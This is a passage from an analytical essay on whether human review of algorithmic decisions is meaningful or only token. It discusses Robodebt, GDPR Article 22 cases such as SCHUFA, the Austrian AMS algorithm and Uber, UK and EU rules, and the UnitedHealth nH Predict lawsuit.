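A written justification alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because officials misled the Cabinet in a document of that kind. Publishing the justification might have stopped it, since the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, identified the main faults in December 2016, about three months after the full launch. The Commission also thought that a law to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. But voters may approve of harsh treatment for an unpopular group, and approval at the start cannot prevent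 reliance from growing later.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from similar evidence that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He would keep the reviewers but design the organisation on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit politicians' powers because any politician may abuse them. His principles include requiring reviewers to justify their decisions, appointing them for limited periods and having them decide collectively.

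Green's safeguards apply mostly before an agency adopts a system, and Laux's mostly while people are using it, so an agency could use both. A benefits office that followed Laux might rotate its reviewers before habits set in and require two of them to agree on every refusal. This would be expensive. If two people had to read each flagged file, the invented agency's 16 minutes per case would become eight minutes for each reader. Two reviewers with the same targets and manager might also make the same mistakes.

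Robodebt is a difficult case for both proposals, because Australia already had institutions whose job was to scrutinise the government. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records the Royal Commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office, the tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal work did nothing to hinder the scheme. Oversight by an outside body can be merely formal, like that of a reviewer who only clicks "approve". The Commission therefore recommended that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman and that the Ombudsman have a stronger power to obtain information.

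### Dignity and accountability

Defenders of individual review can reply that it has purposes besides making decisions more accurate. A person who may lose her income has a claim to explain herself to someone who can understand her, and to know who is answerable for the result. Green recognises part of this argument, citing Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context. Green also notes research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, though he doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

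This reply does not justify every human in the loop. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that debates about oversight focus on the professional who uses the system, when they should focus on whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A reviewer who approves the output in seconds and never contacts the person affected does nothing for that person's dignity. The reviewer's name can be put on the decision, but this does little for accountability if the reviewer cannot explain or change the result.

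The tribunal members in the Robodebt cases came much closer to what the defenders have in mind. They considered each person's circumstances, gave reasons and could cancel the debt, and they were right about the law years before the government admitted it. But they could help only people who managed to appeal, because the department applied each ruling only to the case it decided. The Commission concluded that the department should have referred these rulings to the Department of Social Services to consider an appeal, and should not have kept averaging in disregard of them. If the department had followed the rulings, they would also have protected people who never appealed.

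## European and British law on token human involvement

In the European Union, a decision can be unlawful because its human review was only a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

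An organisation may still let software decide in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It then has to provide safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, these must at least let people bring in a human, put their own case and contest the result. The organisation must also tell people that software decides and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

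An organisation can avoid these duties by having a person take part in the decision, which gives it a reason to add one using as little staff time as possible. Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applications a year. Confirming each refusal in 20 seconds would take an employee 111 hours. If the lender admits that software decides, and 5% of the refused applicants contest the result at 45 minutes each, its staff need 750 hours and it also has to explain its scoring. Ten minutes of real review for each refusal would take more than 3,300 hours.

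Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The Dutch regulator quotes these warnings in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the text of Article 22 doesn't settle how much involvement is enough.

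### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

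The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled on 7 December that it could.

Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", the agency that calculates it has already made an automated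 decision.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it either because it generally doesn't know how the score works. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if no one affected invokes it.

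The judgment makes it harder for a lender or credit agency to rely on an employee's signature on a refusal as evidence of human involvement. According to a paper from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, it covers cases where the outcome depends mainly on the score, even though a human takes the final decision.

How closely a bank's decisions follow a score is still imperfect evidence of how carefully its staff review applications. If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may have clicked through all the files and made 30 exceptions for valued customers, or they may have read every file and concluded that 970 applicants could not afford the loan. The CJEU did not have to distinguish between these possibilities because it took the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks as given. It also did not say what share of refusals would be enough.

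### Proving that a score decided

German courts have disagreed about what an applicant has to prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the case law two years after the judgment, some regional courts have required fairly little proof. The Leipzig court accepted an abstract risk that lenders would follow the score. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score determines lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded €3,000 to a claimant who had documented specific refusals. The Bamberg court awarded €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score solely by automated means. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings.

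Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required concrete evidence that the score determined a particular refusal. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) rejects an injunction against scoring where the claimant has not shown a decision that rested largely on the score. These courts point out that German law requires lenders to consider income and assets too, at least for many loans.

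Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similar view on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a low score could lead its system to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court held that the man could therefore demand an explanation from the credit agency. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the possibility of an automatic refusal was not enough, and the lower court had not established that any person or software had made a decision about him based on the score.

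The stricter courts have a good argument, since the CJEU's conclusion depended on what banks did with low scores. But the applicant, like the patients who sued Cigna, then has to prove what happened from records that the other side holds. Bayreuth's presumption deals with this better, because it would make the side with access to the evidence produce it. SCHUFA may not know what happened inside each bank, but the banks are its customers, so it can ask them more easily than an applicant can.

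OQ's dispute did lead to more openness. The Wiesbaden court later ruled that SCHUFA must explain why a score turned out badly for a consumer, as PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. Germany has been working on a law that would expressly authorise credit scoring. If the law met EU requirements, credit agencies could score people automatically without having to argue that a bank employee made the real decision.

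### Austria's job-centre counsellors

In the CJEU case, one company calculated the score and another used it. Austria's courts had to decide whether the same reasoning applied when a public body calculated the score and its own staff used it. The Public Employment Service (AMS) had developed an algorithm to estimate a job seeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. It used details such as age group, gender, education, health and care duties to sort people into high-, medium- and low-chance groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still get 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

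AMS planned to make the system compulsory for counsellors from January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned it unless AMS found a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but objected that nobody outside AMS could enforce them. It also feared that counsellors with less time for interviews would routinely adopt the score.

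The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the lower court relied on guidelines that told counsellors to discuss the score with the job seeker and then decide for themselves. It treated whether counsellors would actually do so as outside the case. On that reasoning, token review could be lawful as long as the guidelines told counsellors to make their own decisions.

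The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if it largely guides what the recipient does. The lower court therefore had to examine how much the score influenced the counsellors, as well as their formal powers.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time after examining the arrangements in more detail. Counsellors always interviewed the job seeker first. They had training in what the algorithm left out, including motivation, debts and housing, and could see an explanation of each classification. If they doubted a classification, they could ask a designated colleague to check it. They had to correct the result if their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite the correction. The court concluded that the counsellors'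 involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

Poland's counsellors had a similar power but rarely used it, partly because the software logged every change and they feared being questioned about it. Austrian offices also tracked changes, but they did so to step in if a counsellor routinely accepted the algorithm's result. Logging can therefore discourage counsellors from disagreeing with an algorithm or help managers notice when they don't disagree, depending on what the managers are looking for.

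Even so, the Austrian court was partly predicting how people would behave, because the compulsory system never started. It found "no indications" that counsellors would let the score decide. Instructions and training make independent judgement more likely, but they are weaker evidence than a record of what counsellors changed during the pilot and whether the changes were right. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already deleted the data and abandoned the project by the time it won.

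### What Uber failed to prove in 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more demanding of reviewers who had already made decisions. Drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist risk team had investigated and decided. The Court of Appeal did not accept this explanation, although a district court had done so in 2021.

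On 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, or given the drivers a chance to be heard. The court therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated and held that the drivers had a right to information about the reasoning behind them. In a parallel ruling that day, it applied Article 22 to some of the ways Uber allocated rides and set fares.

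Uber lost because it could not show that its human review was more than token. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply, and only the company that claims to have reviewers can readily describe their work. An organisation that keeps no record of its reviews could therefore lose in Amsterdam even if its staff had worked carefully. In the German credit cases, by contrast, higher courts expect the applicant to produce the evidence.

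The missing evidence would not have settled everything, because a well-qualified employee can phone every driver and still confirm every flag. But if nobody speaks to the driver, the reviewer is likely to have little information beyond what the software used, and she may never hear an innocent explanation for a strange route.

### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned decisions that no human reviewed. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

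EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, reports that Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that the block became permanent if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The EDPB says Uber has since ended the violations.

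Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people lost income. The regulator had not published a total either when The Next Web reported the fine in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

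A shorter suspension does less harm, but a driver loses income as soon as the account closes, and a review the next morning cannot restore the fares missed overnight. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, as saying that a human should "first" have reviewed these decisions.

The suspicions against drivers included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Neither usually requires an immediate block, although a platform can object that waiting for a reviewer lets a dishonest driver go on cheating passengers. Uber could withhold the disputed part of a fare while someone checked the route, and keep staff on duty for the rare case in which a passenger was in danger.

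A regulator can prove that nobody reviewed a decision more easily than it can prove that a review was token. If the records show that an account closed seconds after a flag and that no employee opened the file, the regulator needs little other evidence. If an employee approved the closure, the regulator has to find out what she could see, how much time she had, and whether she ever reached a different conclusion. A large fine for having no reviewer therefore gives other platforms a reason to appoint one, but the cheapest way to do so is to pay someone to approve decisions without examining them.

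By 8 October 2026 Uber had appealed, and the EDPB reported no final judicial decision. The appeal could address the disagreement over permanent deactivations. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Britain's Article 22A

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU's Article 22 contains no such definition.

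British organisations also have more freedom to let software decide, because they no longer need to fit every significant decision into one of the EU's three exceptions. The main restriction now covers decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal ground for certain uses of data that Parliament has approved in advance. In every case it must provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

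This makes a token reviewer less useful to a British lender than to an EU one. A British lender that uses ordinary financial data can openly automate its decisions in full if it offers the safeguards, while an EU lender cannot legally do so unless an exception applies. The British lender can still save the cost of the safeguards by claiming that a person took part, so the regulator needs a way to test that claim.

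The ICO proposes one in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It lists five things a person should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
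- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The organisation should apply these criteria to every decision about a person and record how the reviewer took part. The ICO expressly rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks still have no meaningful human involvement. If the invented benefits agency reviewed a random 1% of its 100,000 claims, the other 99,000 decisions would remain solely automated, and the agency would still owe those people the safeguards. For the same reason, the ICO considered that employers had automated the rejection of job applicants whom managers barely looked at.

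The reviewer also has to act before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its later decisions. For example, the ICO treats a bank's credit limits as automated decisions if software sets them and staff look at a case only when the customer objects.

The ICO gives a less convincing example of meaningful involvement, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. If the manager only confirms the number of late arrivals, she adds little. She would add more by asking whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to arrive late.

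The training criterion is also hard to apply to DWP's Advances model, because DWP hides both the score and the flag from its employees. They cannot use any knowledge of the model's limits, though DWP could argue that they don't need it. It would be a mistake to discourage such a design merely because the reviewer knows less about the software, and the final guidance could allow it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a more modest change in its "Digital Omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The proposal would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then lawfully automate more decisions and would have less reason to pretend that a person reviews them, but applicants would lose an argument for having a person decide first. The European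 Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change.

### The Dutch regulator's guidance

The Dutch regulator has published much more detailed advice on making a review meaningful. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and released the result that July, as it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The draft covers the human, the technology, the process and the governance. In it, the regulator offers questions for people who design reviews and says that not every question will suit every case.

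Several of those questions concern what the reviewer knows beyond the algorithm's data. Software might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or penalise a person for leaving an address blank when it is secret for her protection. A reviewer who can ask about these things may correct the mistake. The regulator warns that if the organisation gives the reviewer no room to judge what is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

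The ICO's five criteria help determine whether a particular decision was automated. The Dutch draft says more about how the organisation affects human involvement, with separate headings for workload, routine, the order in which reviewers see information, support, and testing. In one of its examples, an insurance intermediary instructs both reviewers and software designers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers might have the training and formal authority that the ICO looks for, even though their employer has restricted how they use them.

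The draft also suggests that meaningful review is generally easier to arrange for software that follows fixed rules than for machine learning, because a person can trace how a rule produced its result. This helps when a rule is misapplied, but not when the rule itself is wrong, as with income averaging in Michigan and Australia.

Dutch public bodies often use software to choose whom to investigate. In advice to the government, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that an agency may do this without a specific law if it first examines and addresses the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses the case. In an August 2025 letter to the tax authorities, it added that being selected must not automatically have other significant effects (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). If a family's payments stop on the day the software selects it, for example, the review comes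 too late to prevent that harm.

The regulator was not satisfied with the tax authorities' answers. Their response, published by the Belastingdienst, records the regulator's concern that meaningful review did not always follow selection, or that the authorities could not yet show that it had. After the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities might have had particular reason to keep such evidence.

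### The AI Act and whether oversight works

A person can take a real part in a decision without making it much better. Suppose a bank's reviewers spend ten minutes on every refusal and have full authority to change it, but correct only 5% of the software's errors. Article 22 would probably still not apply, because people consider each case.

By contrast, another bank lets software decide every application while an expert monitors the results and stops the system as soon as refusals rise without explanation. Her monitoring may prevent a great deal of harm, but the individual refusals remain solely automated. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a switch, while Article 22 mainly concerns whether there is a real gate.

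The EU's AI Act focuses more on whether oversight can work. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, whether or not a person takes the final decision. A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk because it only performs a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Calling a personal score "decision support" therefore does not exempt it from the rules.

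Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to do things such as understand the system's limits, reverse an output and stop the system. The list is largely the same as the one in the Commission's model procurement clauses. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, at least two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

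Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Dividing duties between the provider and the deployer makes sense because the deployer determines whether caseworkers have time to use the override button that the provider builds.

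These duties are mostly about making good oversight possible. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or expressly requires the deployer to test them with known errors. An employer could train a reviewer thoroughly and then give her 30 seconds per case. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time and that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed, but it would have to argue this on the facts of the case.

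Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A deployer needs to check whether the postponement has become law before relying on either timetable. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, so a delay would not make a token reviewer acceptable under Article 22.

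### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive combines both kinds of rule for people who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, including temporary suspensions like those in the Uber case. A platform cannot avoid this requirement by relying on a contract or the worker's consent, as it can under Article 22. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

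A reviewer's click might satisfy the bare requirement that a human decide, so the directive adds duties that make token review harder to defend. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job, which reduces the personal risk of overriding the software.

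At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must take steps that may include changing the system or ending its use. The evaluation can detect a faulty rule that reviewers apply correctly to one driver after another.

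The platform must also give the worker written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply. That is a long wait for someone who lives on weekly earnings, so the quality of the human decision before the suspension matters more than the right to a review afterwards.

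## How American courts reach the question

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. An American who suspects that nobody really considered her case must rely on some other legal ground, which determines what she has to prove.

Someone affected by an algorithmic decision can sue for breach of contract if the organisation promised that a person would decide. If a public body made the decision, they can claim that it denied them due process, as Houston's teachers did over scores they could not check. If the decisions put a legally protected group at a disadvantage, they may have a discrimination claim whether or not a person took part. Some industries have their own rules. A lender that refuses credit, for instance, must give the applicant its main reasons even if software made the decision.

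Contract has led a federal court in Minnesota to order an unusually detailed inquiry into what an insurer's reviewers do, even though it may seem the weakest of these grounds because it depends on what the organisation promised.

### UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing-home stays

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Its members can choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage, instead of the government's own. After a hospital stay, the plan may pay for rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer reviews the patient's progress to decide how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans with the help of software called nH Predict.

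Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*). In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they say that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. From this it forecasts what care the patient will need, how long she will stay and when she should leave. They allege that UnitedHealth stops paying when the predicted stay ends, whatever the patient's doctors advise.

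The insurer, UnitedHealth Group, agrees that the software forecasts length of stay but describes a more modest use of it in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose the date of the next review. On that date she collects the facility's records and can approve more days, but she cannot refuse them. If she is unsure whether the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a doctor. Only medical directors deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

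Even on this account, the forecast could influence who loses coverage. A doctor can refuse further days only when a case reaches her, and the forecast helps determine when that happens. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same speed, but the software expects one to leave after 14 days and the other after 25. If their coordinators schedule reviews accordingly, the first patient could be refused coverage 11 days earlier, even if the doctor judges both cases carefully and never sees either forecast. UnitedHealth points out that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement and that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway, so the size of the effect depends on how often coordinators depart from the suggested date.

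Relying on reporting by the health news site STAT, the plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days forecast and disciplined or dismissed employees who strayed from the forecasts. It is unclear from the allegation whether the target applied to each patient or to an average. For a patient with a forecast of 18 days, a 1% margin is about four hours. If a coordinator had 50 such patients and the target applied to their total of 900 days, the margin would be nine days, which one slow recovery could use up.

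A target like this would pressure the coordinator long before a doctor looked at the case, because approving more days would count against her but referring the patient to a medical director would not. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the target and the discipline.

Gene Lokken, after whom the case is named, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He could not begin physical therapy until the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that further days were not medically necessary. His family says that his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis and that the insurer did not review them. His appeals failed, and the family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

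### Why the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs brought seven claims, and Judge John Tunheim dismissed five on 13 February 2025. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains how the remaining claims got past two obstacles.

The first obstacle was the appeals process, which none of the plaintiffs had finished. A Medicare patient normally must complete four levels of appeal before she can sue: two reviews by an independent organisation, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs alleged that finishing was practically impossible because UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that reached the later stages.

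Glennette Kell's account illustrates the first part of the allegation. The independent reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had issued another denial the day before. She appealed again after a third notice in October and lost. She says she asked after each denial which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that the insurer would not tell her.

Tunheim had to assume at this stage that such allegations were true. On that basis, he excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals, because the process would have been futile and later payment could not make up for injuries or deaths in the meantime.

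The second obstacle was the Medicare Act, which overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for state rules on licensing and solvency. Tunheim dismissed five of the claims because they would have required the court to consider matters that federal rules already govern, such as which care a plan must cover or whether an insurer reached its decision reasonably.

The claims for breach of contract and the accompanying duty of good faith did not have this problem. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care and did not mention artificial intelligence. A court can decide whether the insurer kept its word by comparing the documents with what happened. In a later clarification, Tunheim limited the contract claims to breaches of those documents.

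The plaintiffs can therefore challenge the lack of a human decision without proving that any particular decision was medically wrong. They can do so because of a sentence that UnitedHealth chose to write. An insurer could tell next year's members that staff decide "with the help of software", which would make a similar claim harder to win. UnitedHealth's sentence is also vague. It mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, and it does not specify how much a person must do to "make" a decision. The judge in the Cigna case thought a doctor who merely pushes a button has not done enough, but he was interpreting a different plan.

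### The alleged "90% error rate"

The best-known figure in the case is a 90% error rate for nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, and they infer the error rate from that. They do not claim to have tested the software. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, also traces the figure to denials that patients challenged.

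According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 200 people would appeal out of every 100,000 denied, and 180 of them would win. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Strong cases may be overrepresented among appeals, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole, but some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

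Both figures are poorly supported. The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. UnitedHealth says the 90% appears to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed about 10% of the denials. These figures cover every kind of treatment and every insurer, so they do not measure nH Predict either.

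A reversal also does not show who made the mistake. If doctors made the denials without relying on the forecast, as UnitedHealth maintains, a high reversal rate would be evidence of the doctors' errors, not the software's. Sometimes nobody was at fault, because the patient's condition changed or the facility sent in a missing record. Measuring the software's errors would require comparing its forecasts with how long patients actually needed care, including patients whose stays the insurer approved in full.

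By the plaintiffs' account, most of their appeals to the independent reviewers failed. This does not refute the 90% figure, because a handful of cases reveals little about the overall rate, and people who win their appeals are less likely to end up with large bills and sue.

### The discovery order of March 2026

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because the facts about the named patients and the wider group were too closely connected. The plaintiffs then asked for seven categories of records, and she ruled on each on 9 March 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the insurer 21 days to comply.

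| Category | What Elkins ordered | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for claims from skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Records about kinds of facility where naviHealth does not use the software, and a broad request about accepted medical standards |
| Development and use | The software's goals, expected benefits, design and use, and the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
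| Purchase and finances | Documents about buying naviHealth to handle this kind of claim, and the savings UnitedHealth expected | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into the use of nH Predict or other AI on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
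| Internal oversight | Documents from UnitedHealth's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of its members | Nothing |
| Staff behind the denials | Contact details for those who decided to end coverage for 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Contact details for the thousands of others involved |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it began using the software. Elkins replied that the plaintiffs needed earlier records to see what had changed. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may have caused the increase, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the denial rate alone cannot show which was responsible. Comparing training manuals and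 performance targets from both periods might show the cause.

The financial records matter because the savings UnitedHealth expected may show what managers wanted from the reviewers. If the company forecast savings from faster paperwork, that would support its account. If the forecast depended on shorter stays, the plaintiffs could argue that the company had counted on more denials before any doctor had seen the patients. Even then, some stays might have been longer than necessary, and Medicare lets private plans manage stays for that reason.

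One of the closer rulings concerned incentives. UnitedHealth had offered records about the medical directors, since only they can deny coverage. Elkins also required records about the coordinators, who deal with patients and facilities every day. If coordinators did have a 1% target, their evaluations are likely to contain evidence of it, and an inquiry confined to the doctors might have missed it.

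The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code and data because the contract claims do not depend on how the software calculates a forecast. Houston's teachers needed to reproduce their scores to show mistakes in them. The Lokken plaintiffs have to show that the insurer let the forecast replace a clinical decision, which it could have done even if the forecast was excellent. Without the data, however, they will find it harder to argue that the software was so inaccurate that an attentive doctor would often have rejected its output.

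The outcomes of individual reviews would show the software's influence better than a comparison of its forecast dates with the dates when coverage ended. Close agreement between the dates would fit the plaintiffs' case, but it would also fit UnitedHealth's, because coordinators use the forecasts to schedule the reviews at which coverage can end. If doctors extended many stays past the forecast date when the records supported it, the forecast probably did not decide when coverage ended. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if doctors almost never granted such extensions.

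With the names of staff who handled 300 patients' cases, the plaintiffs can ask those staff what they read and whether they felt free to disagree. If the parties choose the 300 patients at random, they could estimate how often something happened to within about six percentage points.

### The insurer's defence and the next steps

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In 2025 Judge Tunheim recorded that the company denied "any use" of nH Predict. In its memorandum of February 2026, the company describes several uses, so either its position has changed or the judge was summarising a narrower denial. The company adds that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the software for requests for advance approval.

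Elkins expressly left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later. No judge or jury has decided it.

The two sides are now also arguing about money. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure of their loss is the extra premium they paid for human review they did not receive. This measure treats human oversight as part of the product, so a patient could in principle recover that part of her premium without proving that she needed another week in the nursing home. Kell paid $130 a month, but it is hard to calculate how much of that was for human review because nobody sells an otherwise identical plan without the promise of it.

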